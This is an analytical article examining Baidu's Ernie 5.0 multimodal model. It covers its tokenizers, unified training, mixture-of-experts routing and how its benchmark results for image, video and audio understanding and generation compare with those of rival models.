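The method comes from a smaller model by members of the same team. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *VideoAR* on short clips of people doing things such as playing sports. Their tokenizer, the program that turns data into tokens, compressed each clip into five frames of 8 × 8 tokens. The model generated a clip in 0.86 seconds and 30 steps, which would fit six scales for each of the five frames. The best earlier autoregressive model in their comparison took 11.27 seconds and 323 steps, and its clips were slightly worse on the standard measure of how closely generated videos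 resemble real ones.

Researchers have not settled whether a frame is the best unit to predict. *Autoregressive Video Generation beyond Next Frames Prediction* (2025), which describes an unrelated system also called VideoAR, compared several units and found that blocks covering part of the picture over a short stretch of time gave better quality and speed than whole frames. Another system, InfinityStar, generates video in fixed-length clips, according to *WALL-SS* (2026). Ji and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained on fairly short sequences and had not fully explored how well long videos stay consistent. Their largest model made four-second clips, which it could extend step by step to more than 20 seconds.

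### Visual tokens made of bits

Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni has a text vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Pictures need a far larger vocabulary because a patch of skin or grass can vary in an enormous number of ways.

Ernie 5.0's visual tokens are strings of bits. A string of b bits can take 2ᵇ values, so 32 bits give about 4.3 billion possible codes, too many for any practical model to give each one a separate probability. *Infinity* (2024), the source of the method, avoids this by predicting the bits themselves, so a 32-bit token takes 32 yes-or-no predictions. Baidu's VideoAR used 48 bits per token, enough for about 281 trillion codes.

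A larger vocabulary preserves more detail but is harder to learn. The ERNIE Team trained several tokenizers with increasing numbers of bits, started Ernie 5.0 on a low-bit one and moved to the others during training, so that the model could learn roughly what things look like before picking up subtler differences. The team reported that this made early training more stable and improved the pictures. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* gives neither the numbers of bits nor a comparison with a model that used the largest vocabulary from the start, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

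### Learning to recover from mistakes

Autoregressive models can accumulate errors over long outputs. During training, the model predicts the next group from correct earlier groups, but when it generates a video, it predicts from its own earlier output, which contains mistakes. A slightly misshapen hand in the third frame can become worse in the fourth, and the model hasn't been trained to repair it.

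During training, the ERNIE Team randomly flipped bits in the earlier tokens but still trained the model to predict the correct current ones, so that it would learn not to rely completely on its input. With 48 bits per token and a flip rate of 10%, for example, about five bits in each token would be wrong.

Ji and colleagues increased the damage as a video went on because mistakes build up. In VideoAR, they picked the flip rate at random from a range that started at 0 to 25%, and both ends of the range rose by one percentage point per frame. They also started each new frame with at least as much damage as the previous one had ended with.

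Their experiments suggest that these methods help a little. The rising flip rate improved the video-quality measure from 94.95 to 93.57 (lower is better), and carrying the damage over between frames improved it to 92.50. They trained these models for only 1,000 steps each, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a full training run. Another technique hides random earlier frames so that the model doesn't rely on them too much. It raised the overall score on VBench, a set of video tests, from 76.22 to 77.00, but the score for how well videos match their prompts fell from 66.64 to 65.89.

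Ernie 5.0 uses the bit flips and the hidden frames, and limits how far back in a video it can look. The technical report doesn't measure what each contributes at Ernie's much larger size.

### Sound

Ernie 5.0's audio tokenizer divides a recording into 80-millisecond positions, or 12.5 per second. A single code would be too crude to capture the word, the voice and the background noise at once, so the tokenizer gives each position several codes. Each code after the first represents what the earlier ones left out, much as 73.4 can be written as 70, then 3, then 0.4.

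The first code mainly represents meaning. If two people say "good morning", their first codes should be similar, while the later codes differ because they record the tone of voice and other details of the sound.

Several codes per position could make recordings very long. Baidu doesn't give the number of codes, but suppose there are eight. A minute of speech has:

60 × 12.5 = 750 positions

Writing out all the codes one after another would give:

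750 × 8 = 6,000 tokens

At 12.5 positions per second, Ernie 5.0's limit of 128,000 tokens corresponds to about 2 hours and 50 minutes of sound. If each position took up eight tokens instead of one, the limit would be about 21 minutes.

To keep the sequence short, the model handles all the codes for a position together. For audio input, it looks up a list of numbers for each code and adds the lists together, so each position takes up one place in the sequence.

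When it speaks, it spreads the predictions over its layers. The model is a stack of layers, each of which refines the list of numbers that the model holds for each position. Near the top of the stack, one layer's output is used to predict the first code. The model adds that code's numbers to its working list, and a higher layer uses the result to predict the second code. This goes on until all the codes are done:

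P(c₁, …, c₈ | past) = P(c₁ | past) × P(c₂ | past, c₁) × … × P(c₈ | past, c₁, …, c₇)

The model therefore produces all eight codes in a single pass through its layers instead of eight. Each code also depends on the ones before it, unlike the tokens in one grid of an image. However, the first code, which carries most of the meaning, has to come from a layer below the top, so the model has slightly fewer layers to compute it. A separate decoder then turns the codes into sound, and an extra input sets the speaker's voice.

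### How the model reads pictures

Ernie 5.0 generates images as bit codes, but it doesn't use the same codes to interpret the images it is given. The tokenizer has to compress an image heavily to turn it into bits, which could lose details such as the small print on an invoice.

For understanding, the model therefore uses visual features that two kinds of network produce before the compression. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over the picture and is good at local detail, such as the strokes of a letter. A vision transformer (ViT) compares patches from all over the picture and is better at recognising what it shows.

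The model merges the two sets of features into one sequence. For a still image, it takes four neighbouring patches, each with one list of numbers from the CNN and one from the ViT. It uses *attention*, an operation that updates each list with the most relevant information from the others, and then averages the eight lists into one token. For video, it does the same with 16 patches from four neighbouring frames, turning 32 lists into one token.

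If a still image and a video frame each have 1,024 patches, the image takes up 1,024 ÷ 4 = 256 tokens. Four frames of video have 4,096 patches and take up 4,096 ÷ 16 = 256 tokens, the same as one still image, although the model may miss something that is visible only for a moment.

The ERNIE Team wrote that a simpler way of combining the CNN and ViT features made understanding worse. Combining them with attention worked better than using either one alone, especially on documents and charts. The team gave no scores for these comparisons.

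Ernie 5.0 also gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. In text and audio, all three are the same, so the seventh token in a sequence is at (7, 7, 7). In video, the first number identifies the frame and the other two give the token's place within it.

The coarse and fine versions of a picture also have to line up. If a picture is four units wide and the finest grid has four columns, the columns' centres are at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. A grid with two columns has centres at 1 and 3, and a single token covering the whole picture has its centre at 2. The model uses these centres as positions, so it can tell which part of the coarse picture a fine token corrects. Qwen3-Omni also uses separate position numbers for time, height and width, so this part of the design does not depend on training everything together.

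### How unified is it?

Baidu's description of Ernie 5.0 as "unified" is accurate for the backbone. The same network processes all four modalities, it was trained on them in the same run, and the router can send any token to any expert. The parts around the backbone are more specialised.

The clearest exception is fine detail in images and videos, which a *diffusion model* adds. The backbone makes only low-resolution versions, because high-resolution ones need so many tokens that each training step would have fit fewer examples. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. The ERNIE Team trained this one separately, partly to keep its different training method from interfering with the backbone's.

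Using a diffusion model is a sensible engineering decision, but it is also close to what the team criticised in other systems. The team objected to late fusion because the attached generators work on one modality and do not learn autoregressively, and both are true of the diffusion model. The difference is that in Ernie 5.0 the backbone determines what is in the picture and where, and the diffusion model adds the fine detail. If someone asks for three red cups on a table, the backbone has to get the number of cups right.

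Understanding and generating images are also less closely connected than a single prediction task suggests. The model reads images as CNN and ViT features but generates them as bit codes, so it has to learn two ways of representing the same object. Both seem to come from different stages of the same visual system, which makes the design more unified than one with two unrelated encoders. But the split was avoidable, since Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, used a single encoder for both tasks in much smaller models. It did better at both than the kind of encoder developers normally choose for generating images.

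The ERNIE Team trained the backbone from scratch, but on tokens shaped partly by other models. The team trained the first audio code to match the output of Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, and used existing vision models to help the visual tokenizer preserve meaning. During training, the tokenizers ran on separate machines and sent their results to the backbone.

Other recent systems divide the work differently:

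| System | Takes in | Produces | How it makes pictures or sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 5.0 | Text, images, video, audio | Text, images, video, audio | The backbone predicts codes, and a separate diffusion model sharpens pictures and video |
| Qwen3-Omni | Text, images, video, audio | Text, speech | A second model predicts speech codes |
| Tong and colleagues | Text, images, video | Text, images, video frames | The backbone itself does the diffusion |
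| VideoAR | Text, images, video | Video | The model predicts bit codes, scale by scale |

Ernie 5.0 nominally has the widest range of outputs of the four, but Baidu was still working on combining them. Ji and colleagues' project page shows clips from VideoAR-Pro, which they describe as a preliminary internal prototype for generating video and audio together.

### Does training everything together help?

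It is unclear whether joint training prevented the losses the team was worried about. The simplest test would be to train two more models of the same size as Ernie 5.0, one on text alone and one by late fusion, and compare all three. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* has no such comparison, even at a small scale. Its controlled experiments with small models test elastic training, Baidu's method of training smaller models inside a large one.

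Other researchers have made similar comparisons and mostly found that learning from pictures does little harm to a model's ability to predict text. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. The researchers suspected that the decline came from the captions, which are written differently from most web pages, rather than from the images.

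*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) kept the text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The models with multimodal training did better on written questions about spatial relationships, so some of what they learned from pictures carried over to text.

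Both experiments added pictures to a fixed amount of text. They show that the modalities can share a network without much conflict, but training on the extra data still takes computing time. A company with a fixed budget would have to train on less text to make room for the pictures, which could weaken the model.

There is also evidence that late fusion can avoid the problem. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) added vision to finished language models and kept 70% of the further training data as text. Average text scores stayed within a point of those of a model trained further on text alone. Alibaba found that Qwen3-Omni's base model matched text-only and vision-only models of the same size, and credited this largely to mixing the modalities early in training. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), a later version did about as well as its counterpart without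 audio on image tasks, and better on video.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs most directly. The study covers 457 models, most with between 300 million and 4 billion active parameters, with every part trained from scratch. In *early fusion*, one network handles text and nearly raw image patches from the first layer. Given the same amount of computation, it predicted about as accurately as late fusion but needed fewer parameters, so the finished model takes fewer computing resources to run. Ernie 5.0 is between the two designs, because it trains one backbone on everything but first processes pictures with a CNN and a ViT.

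Shukor and colleagues also compared models trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but they could need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images. Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 on trillions of tokens of text, so it probably had enough data to close this gap.

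These results make the "ability seesaw" a weak reason for training everything from scratch, since developers can apparently avoid it by keeping enough text in the training data. A better reason is that the same backbone can learn to produce pictures, video and sound as well as understand them. Shukor and colleagues didn't test how well that works, because their models took in images but produced only text.

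## Image, video and audio benchmarks

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* states that Ernie, a single network trained on text, images, video and audio, "consistently matches or outperforms specialized baselines" on text and multimodal tests. However, many of the models in its comparisons are not specialists. In tests of answering questions about images, most of the other models are general ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Specialists appear mainly in tests of generating images, video and speech.

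### Questions about pictures and videos

The team compared Ernie with four other models on 22 benchmarks in which a model looks at an image or a video and answers in text. Eight of them show the pattern (scores are percentages, with the highest in bold):

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ernie 5.0 | Qwen3-VL Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMAreBlind | Simple shapes, such as whether two circles overlap | **91.38** | 75.13 | 76.54 | 69.60 | 80.83 |
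| DocVQA | Finding facts in scanned documents | **95.45** | 95.44 | 91.43 | 94.16 | 90.70 |
| ChartQA | Reading ordinary charts | 87.80 | 84.60 | 84.08 | 78.24 | **89.44** |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | Drawing conclusions from charts in scientific papers | 67.10 | 63.00 | 67.80 | 81.10 | **81.40** |
| CountBench | Counting objects in photographs | 96.54 | 92.67 | 91.00 | 88.88 | **97.35** |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with pictures | 68.63 | 68.28 | 68.80 | 78.40 | **81.00** |
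| VisuLogic | Visual logic puzzles with four options | 32.00 | 31.93 | 32.80 | 29.80 | **37.60** |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos with subtitles | 81.35 | 80.97 | 86.90 | 87.36 | **88.40** |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on 19 of the 22 benchmarks, and Ernie on two. Ernie did better against the older models, beating GPT-5 on 12 benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten. It also beat Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the closest thing to a specialist in this group, on 16.

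Ernie's 0.01-point lead on DocVQA is effectively a tie, since the validation set has 5,349 questions and 0.01 points is worth about half a question. Its lead on VLMAreBlind is large, but the test is narrow. It uses pictures of simple shapes, such as overlapping circles and crossing lines. Short programs can draw unlimited numbers of similar pictures, so a developer can easily train a model on them. Baidu may have trained Ernie on such pictures, or Ernie's visual features may preserve fine detail well.

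Ernie 5.0 is good at reading what is on a page but weaker at reasoning about it. It was less than 2 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on ChartQA, but 14 points behind on the harder CharXiv questions. It has the same weakness in its text results, so the cause may be its reasoning rather than its vision.

Video was a weak area for Ernie, which came fourth of five models on all three video benchmarks, ahead of only Qwen3-VL. On VideoMME, which has 2,700 questions, it scored 7 points below Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of about 190 questions. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at a time and Ernie accepts 128,000, so Ernie may have processed fewer frames of the longer videos.

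Baidu has published two different ChartQA scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave 76.3% in November, according to *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids*, and 84.08% in its technical report three months later. A change in the prompt or scoring method could explain the difference, but it is larger than most of the gaps between Ernie and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the report.

The November figures also include Baidu's small open-weight model, ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking. It scored 87.1% on ChartQA, compared with 87.8% for Ernie 5.0, and 858 out of 1,000 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, compared with 878. Baidu built the small model by adding a vision encoder to a text model. Good document reading evidently doesn't require joint training from scratch. Baidu also charged about a sixth as much for the small model as for Ernie 5.0, so a company that mainly wants to extract numbers from charts has little reason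 to pay for the flagship.

The ERNIE Team also tested its base model on 14 of the image benchmarks. Post-training raised 13 of the scores. Reading tasks gained very little, with ChartQA up 0.12 points and OCRBench up 3 points out of 1,000, while VisualPuzzle, a set of logic puzzles, rose by more than 10 points. This pattern supports the team's view that the model acquired its visual perception during pre-training and that post-training mostly improved its reasoning. The team added that late-fusion models typically need much more tuning to reach this level, but it did not test a late-fusion base model.

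### Votes on answers about pictures

LMArena's vision ranking works like its text ranking, except that the user's prompt includes an image. The models still answer in writing, so the votes don't measure how well they generate images. Baidu entered preview-1120 in the vision ranking on 21 November 2025 and preview-1220 on 7 January 2026. The January release, ERNIE-5.0-0110, appeared only in the text ranking.

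On 6 February, Arena (2026) ranked Baidu's only remaining entry 15th of 94, with 1,216 ±11 points from 3,623 votes. This was almost certainly preview-1220, the newer of the two. Its rank could have been anywhere from 9th to 25th. The leader, a Google model, had 1,289 points, so Ernie would be expected to win about 40% of votes against it, compared with nearly 46% against the leader of the text ranking three weeks earlier.

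Arena votes are less favourable to Ernie than Baidu's benchmarks are. In Baidu's tests, Ernie was roughly level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Arena, the Google entry in seventh place, almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 30 points ahead of Ernie, so users would prefer its answer to Ernie's about 54% of the time.

Ernie was not the top Chinese model for images in February either, as two models from Moonshot AI ranked above it, the better one by 35 points. According to Arena, the first of these joined on 29 January, so Ernie may well have led the Chinese models in mid-January. If so, its lead was slight, because Alibaba's best model was 5 points behind it in February.

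By 13 March, Baidu's entry was in 20th place with 1,223 ±12 points (Arena, 2026). Its score had hardly changed, but five Chinese models now ranked higher: one from ByteDance, two from Moonshot and two from Alibaba. All except ByteDance's had open weights.

Gemini 3 Pro also came first in an outside test. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models for *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告*, an annual report on image understanding led by the University of Hong Kong. They used more than 300 original questions that a model could answer only by looking at the picture. They found that most models were good at basic recognition and that reasoning separated the leaders from the rest. Every model was weakest at judging composition and mood. The only Baidu model they discuss is Ernie 4.5, which did well on safety.

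### Generating images

Baidu's evidence on image generation is a single benchmark, GenEval. A model receives prompts such as "two clocks and a green bench", and a program that recognises objects checks whether the picture contains the right things in the right number, colour and position. The scores were:

| Model | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 91.0 |
| Ernie 5.0 | 90.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 89.0 |
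| Ernie 5.0 base model | 88.4 |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | 85.4 |
| GPT-Image (OpenAI) | 84.0 |

GenEval has 553 prompts and usually scores four pictures for each, or 2,212 in total. The gap between Ernie and Qwen-Image is therefore about 20 pictures, which is small enough to be due to chance, so Ernie did match the specialist image models on this test.

GenEval does not score beauty, so the result does not demonstrate "high-aesthetic images" with fine detail, as the ERNIE Team wrote. If the prompt asks for a green bench and two clocks, a picture passes as long as the program recognises them, even if the bench has five crooked legs and the light comes from two directions. A picture with three clocks fails, however beautiful it is.

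Image generators rank differently on LMArena, where people vote, than on GenEval. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) copied LMArena's image generator ranking in February 2026. Nano Banana Pro, listed there as Gemini 3 Pro Image, was third with 1,233 points, behind a newer OpenAI model and a higher-resolution version of itself. Qwen-Image, which beat it on GenEval, was not in the top six. When most good generators can put the right objects in a picture, people choose by lighting, texture and style, which GenEval doesn't measure.

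### Generating video

For video, the team used VBench, which combines 16 automatic measures into two scores. The quality score covers the look of the clip, including flicker, smoothness of motion and whether a person's appearance stays the same from frame to frame. The semantic score covers whether the clip matches the prompt.

| Model | Quality | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (Google) | **85.70** | 82.49 | **85.06** |
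| Ernie 5.0 | 84.40 | **83.40** | 84.20 |
| Wan2.1-14B (Alibaba) | 85.59 | 76.11 | 83.69 |
| HunyuanVideo-1 (Tencent) | 85.07 | 76.88 | 83.43 |

VBench gives quality four times the weight of the semantic score. For Ernie:

(4 × 84.40 + 83.40) / 5 = 84.20

Ernie had the best semantic score but the lowest quality score of the four. If the two scores were weighted equally, Ernie would score 83.90 overall and Veo 3 would score 84.10. These results fit Ernie's design, in which a backbone that also understands language determines what appears in the clip, but they are only weak evidence for it because the models also differ in size and training data.

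The quality scores differ by only 1.3 points, and a viewer could easily rank the models differently. A program is much better at detecting flicker than at detecting a laugh that looks false or a glass that falls too slowly. VBench also does not measure sound, which Veo 3 can generate with the picture. Newer competing models were available by February 2026, since Arena had added Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 to its video rankings the previous October.

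Arena's changelog shows no version of Ernie 5.0 in its rankings for generated images or video. Baidu's claims about Ernie's image and video generation therefore rest on its own automatic tests, which are less informative than human votes would have been. Outside testers may not have had access to these features, since Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* lists text as the preview's only output.

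### Recognising speech and other sounds

The usual measure of speech recognition is the error rate. It compares the model's transcript with a correct one and counts wrong, missing and extra words:

error rate = (wrong + missing + extra) / words in the correct transcript

For Chinese, testers usually count characters instead of words. If a 200-character passage has two wrong characters and one missing, the error rate is 3/200, or 1.5%.

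| Recordings | Ernie 5.0 | Kimi-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISHELL-1: Mandarin read aloud | **0.31** | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.04 |
| Fleurs: Mandarin read aloud | **0.83** | 2.69 | 2.20 | 4.98 |
| LibriSpeech: clear English audiobooks | **1.16** | 1.28 | 1.22 | 2.74 |
| WenetSpeech: Chinese internet audio | 7.27 | 5.37 | **4.69** | 10.94 |
| WenetSpeech: Chinese meetings | 7.36 | 6.28 | **5.89** | 12.08 |

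Ernie transcribed clearly read speech very accurately, making about three errors per thousand characters on AISHELL-1, half as many as Kimi-Audio, Moonshot's specialised audio model. On real meetings it made about 74 per thousand, while Qwen3-Omni made 59. Developers have had AISHELL-1 since 2017, including training recordings made in the same way as the test, so a very low error rate there is a poor guide to accuracy on noisy speech. The last row is more relevant for anyone who wants minutes of a meeting.

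Ernie also had the highest scores on TUT2017 (68.09%) and CochlScene (82.77%), which test whether a model can recognise a place, such as a bus or a café, from its background noise. It came fifth of six on VocalSound (90.73%), which uses coughs, laughs and other noises people make.

### Spoken conversation got worse in places

VoiceBench tests how well a model answers spoken questions. Post-training should make a model a better assistant, but here it had mixed effects:

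| VoiceBench test | What it asks for | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-QA | Facts, asked in a range of accents | 86.44 | 77.58 |
| CommonEval | Open-ended answers, marked out of 5 | 4.39 | 3.74 |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended answers, marked out of 5 | 4.65 | 4.62 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 71.17 | 72.67 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice science questions | 88.35 | 92.97 |
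| MMSU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 76.61 | 84.68 |

SD-QA has 553 questions, so Ernie gave about 49 fewer correct answers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Ernie's CommonEval score was the lowest of the six finished models in the comparison.

SD-QA and CommonEval use recordings of real people, while the other four tests use computer-generated voices. Post-training might therefore have made Ernie worse at understanding natural speech, although it apparently got better at recognizing real speech, as its error rate on real meetings fell from 22.85% to 7.36% over the same period.

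The change is more likely to be in how Ernie answers. A program can easily check multiple-choice answers, which makes such questions convenient for training, and both multiple-choice scores rose. Free answers are harder to reward correctly, and Ernie's score on written Chinese factual questions also fell after post-training, though by less. AlpacaEval doesn't quite fit this explanation, because its answers are open-ended too and its score barely moved.

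The ERNIE Team did not explain the losses. It called Ernie competitive on VoiceBench and cited the two tests with the largest gains, MMSU and OpenBookQA, as examples. SD-QA is probably more relevant to a voice assistant, because people seldom ask multiple-choice questions aloud. GPT-4o-Audio scored 90.10% on SD-QA and Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.39%.

### Speaking aloud

Baidu tested speech synthesis by having Ernie read the sentences in SEED-TTS aloud. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and the error rate measures how often the transcript differed from the original text. Ernie's error rate was 1.35% in Chinese and 1.54% in English, which placed it sixth and third respectively among the 11 finished systems. CosyVoice 3, a specialised speech system from Alibaba, had error rates of 0.71% and 1.45%.

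Post-training greatly reduced the Chinese error rate, which had been 3.41%. But the test measures only whether the words are clear, so a flat voice with perfect pronunciation can score higher than a warm, natural one. The team published no listener ratings.

### Does one model match the specialists?

Baidu's claim mainly overstates how consistently Ernie 5.0 performs against specialist models. Ernie matched the best image generators on GenEval, but CosyVoice 3 made about half as many errors as Ernie when speaking Chinese. Ernie beat Kimi-Audio on four of the eight speech-recognition tests and lost on the other four. It would be fairer to say that Ernie came close to the specialists on most of Baidu's tests, which is still impressive for a single model that covers so many tasks.

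Joint training may still make Ernie worse at individual tasks. By Baidu's account, Ernie has 2.4 trillion parameters, about 170 times as many as Wan2.1-14B, so it should have the capacity for several skills. A specialist model of Ernie's size might be much better at its one task. Businesses can also use different models for different tasks. One that needs only transcripts of Chinese meetings could use Qwen3-Omni, which made a fifth fewer errors than Ernie with a far smaller network.

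## The mixture of experts and what its routing statistics show

Ernie 5.0 can be far larger than the specialist models because the routers in its MoE layers activate fewer than 3% of its parameters for each token. The ERNIE Team says the routing also lets four modalities share one network without interfering with each other, and supports this with three analyses of which experts the tokens are sent to.

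### One layer, step by step

Like each token, each expert in an MoE layer has its own list of numbers. To score an expert for a token, the router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the total to a standard scale, for instance from 0 to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, write the result as:

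h = u + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + g_N E_N(u)

Here u is the token's list when it enters the layer, h is the list when it leaves, and Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i. The weight gᵢ is expert i's score if that expert is among the top k, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The layer runs the first two experts and skips the others. If the first expert's output for some entry in the list is 2 and the second's is −1, the entry changes by:

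0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.0

The next layer has its own router and its own experts, so the same token may get a quite different treatment there.

### Keeping all the experts in use

Without load balancing, a router tends to send a growing share of tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to get more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router becomes more likely to choose it. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that the rarely used experts then get too little training, while the heavily used ones become bottlenecks.

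The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty for uneven use of the experts. It can conflict with the model's main task, because it may discourage sending a token to the best expert for it. Wang and colleagues found that a strong penalty made predictions worse, while a weak one left a few experts processing most of the tokens.

Ernie 5.0 gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top k experts. After each training batch, the program lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer, always by the same small amount, such as 0.001.

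Suppose an overused expert scores 0.520 for a token and an underused one scores 0.510, with room for only one more expert. After six batches, the biases are −0.006 and +0.006, so the totals are 0.514 and 0.516, and the layer chooses the underused expert. It still weights that expert's output by the original score of 0.510. The bias affects only the choice of experts, so it doesn't add a second training objective.

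Wang and colleagues tested this on language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more tokens than an even share in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger one. With the bias method, it received 4% more in both. The main gain was in balance, though the models also predicted text slightly better, by about 0.6% on the standard measure.

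Ernie 5.0 is hundreds of times larger than those models. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, the team changed the biases in steps of 0.0001 during the first stage of pre-training and 0.00001 later, because smaller steps reduced the swings in load from one batch to the next. Wang and colleagues had found that 0.001 worked best, and reported that 0.0001 left the load uneven early in training.

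### What extreme sparsity costs

The ERNIE Team calls the model "ultra-sparse". By their developers' figures, other large Chinese models compare as follows:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Ernie 4.5 | 424 billion | 47 billion | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Ernie 5.0 | 2.4 trillion | under 72 billion | under 3% |

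If Ernie 5.0's activation rate is close to the limit, Kimi K2 is nearly as sparse. Ernie would then use about twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek or Kimi, so each token would take more computation, even though those parameters are a small percentage of its total.

Sparsity saves computation but not memory, so during training Baidu spread the experts of each layer over 64 devices, which then had to exchange tokens. If a router picks eight experts at random, they sit on about 7.6 different devices on average:

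64 × (1 − (63/64)⁸) ≈ 7.6

The token's list has to travel to nearly all of those devices, and the results have to come back. In a model with 54 layers, such as Ernie 4.5, one token requires roughly 800 transfers. The experts' calculations are short, so the devices can easily spend much of their time waiting for data.

Uneven routing makes this worse. If one device receives three times its share of tokens, it needs about three times the working memory, and the other devices wait for it to finish. Some systems avoid the problem by dropping the excess tokens, which then skip the layer's experts. The ERNIE Team dropped no tokens, to protect the model's quality, so training sometimes ran out of memory, especially near the start. The small bias steps may have contributed, given what Wang and colleagues found about early training.

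The team kept training going despite the memory shortage by storing intermediate results in an 8-bit format, moving some of them off the accelerators when memory ran out, and splitting large memory requests into smaller ones. Very sparse models require a lot of this kind of engineering.

Baidu has not disclosed Ernie 5.0's number of layers, its number of experts per layer, or k, but the activation rate gives a rough minimum for the experts per layer if k is known. If k were 8 in every layer, as in Ernie 4.5, each layer would need at least 267 experts (8 ÷ 0.03), and would probably have 320 or more, because 320 is the next number that divides evenly among 64 devices. But k could just as well be 4 or 16.

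### Separate experts or a shared pool

Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT*, the download page for the largest Ernie 4.5 model, lists 64 experts for text and another 64 for vision. Each token goes to eight experts from its own modality's group. Ernie 5.0 instead sends tokens of all modalities through the same router to the same pool of experts, and the router gets no label identifying a token's modality.

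Baidu argued that separate groups of experts kept one modality from hindering the learning of another. They also suited the training of Ernie 4.5, in which Baidu trained the text parameters first and added the vision experts later, so learning from pictures did not have to overwrite the experts that already handled text. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) gives some support for this concern. It describes a language model adapted to generate images, and partly attributes the model's losses on text benchmarks to both modalities using the same experts. That risk is smaller for Ernie 5.0, which learned all its modalities together from the start.

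Separate groups can also save memory, because a company that needs only text can leave out the vision experts. Baidu offers a text-only Ernie 4.5 with 300 billion parameters instead of 424 billion. *MoMa* (2024), which describes another model with separate groups, adds that the design avoids wasting computation on experts specialised in the wrong modality.

The ERNIE Team begins its case for a shared pool with the difficulty of dividing experts by hand. A developer has to choose only one split for text and images, but with four modalities, some of which the model both understands and generates, there are many more ways to get the proportions wrong. With a shared pool, training determines the proportions, and an expert that learns something useful from video can also apply it to text. Separate groups also complicate the software. vLLM's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-PT*, a guide to running Ernie 4.5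 with that program, warns that two common ways of speeding up a model do not work with Ernie 4.5's separate experts.

Experiments elsewhere mostly favour sharing experts between text and images, but the comparisons are imperfect. Shukor and colleagues trained some models with a shared pool of eight experts and others that sent all image tokens to one network and all text tokens to another. The shared pool did clearly better on captions and on documents mixing text with images, but some of its advantage may have come from extra capacity, since it apparently had eight networks to the other design's two. Tong and colleagues also found that learned routing beat the hand-made divisions they tried, including for pictures that required factual knowledge.

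*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022) contains the closest test of Ernie 4.5's approach, though in a much smaller model that matches pictures with captions. Separate pools of experts performed about as well as a shared pool. The separate pools were more stable and needed no extra penalties in training, but were harder to extend to many modalities. Baidu's change to a shared pool therefore looks reasonable for a model with four modalities, though these results give little reason to expect better scores from it.

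*Soft Modality Guided Expert Specialization in MoE VLMs* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps a shared pool of experts but encourages them to specialise by modality. Across four models, average scores rose by 0.9% on multimodal tasks and 4.2% on language tasks, and communication between devices fell by 56.1%. A very sparse model such as Ernie 5.0 might benefit even more from reduced communication.

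### Which experts each modality uses

In its first analysis, the ERNIE Team counted how often the router chose each expert in the first, middle and last layers. Some experts processed text, images, video and audio, while others processed mainly one modality. Routing was concentrated on fewer experts for images, video and audio than for text. It was also more concentrated for image generation and audio than for image understanding.

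The experts therefore specialised without being instructed to. This is not very surprising, because although the router gets no label, it gets each token's list of numbers, and a list computed from an image patch looks quite different from one computed from a word. Similar specialisation appeared in Shukor and colleagues' shared pool of experts.

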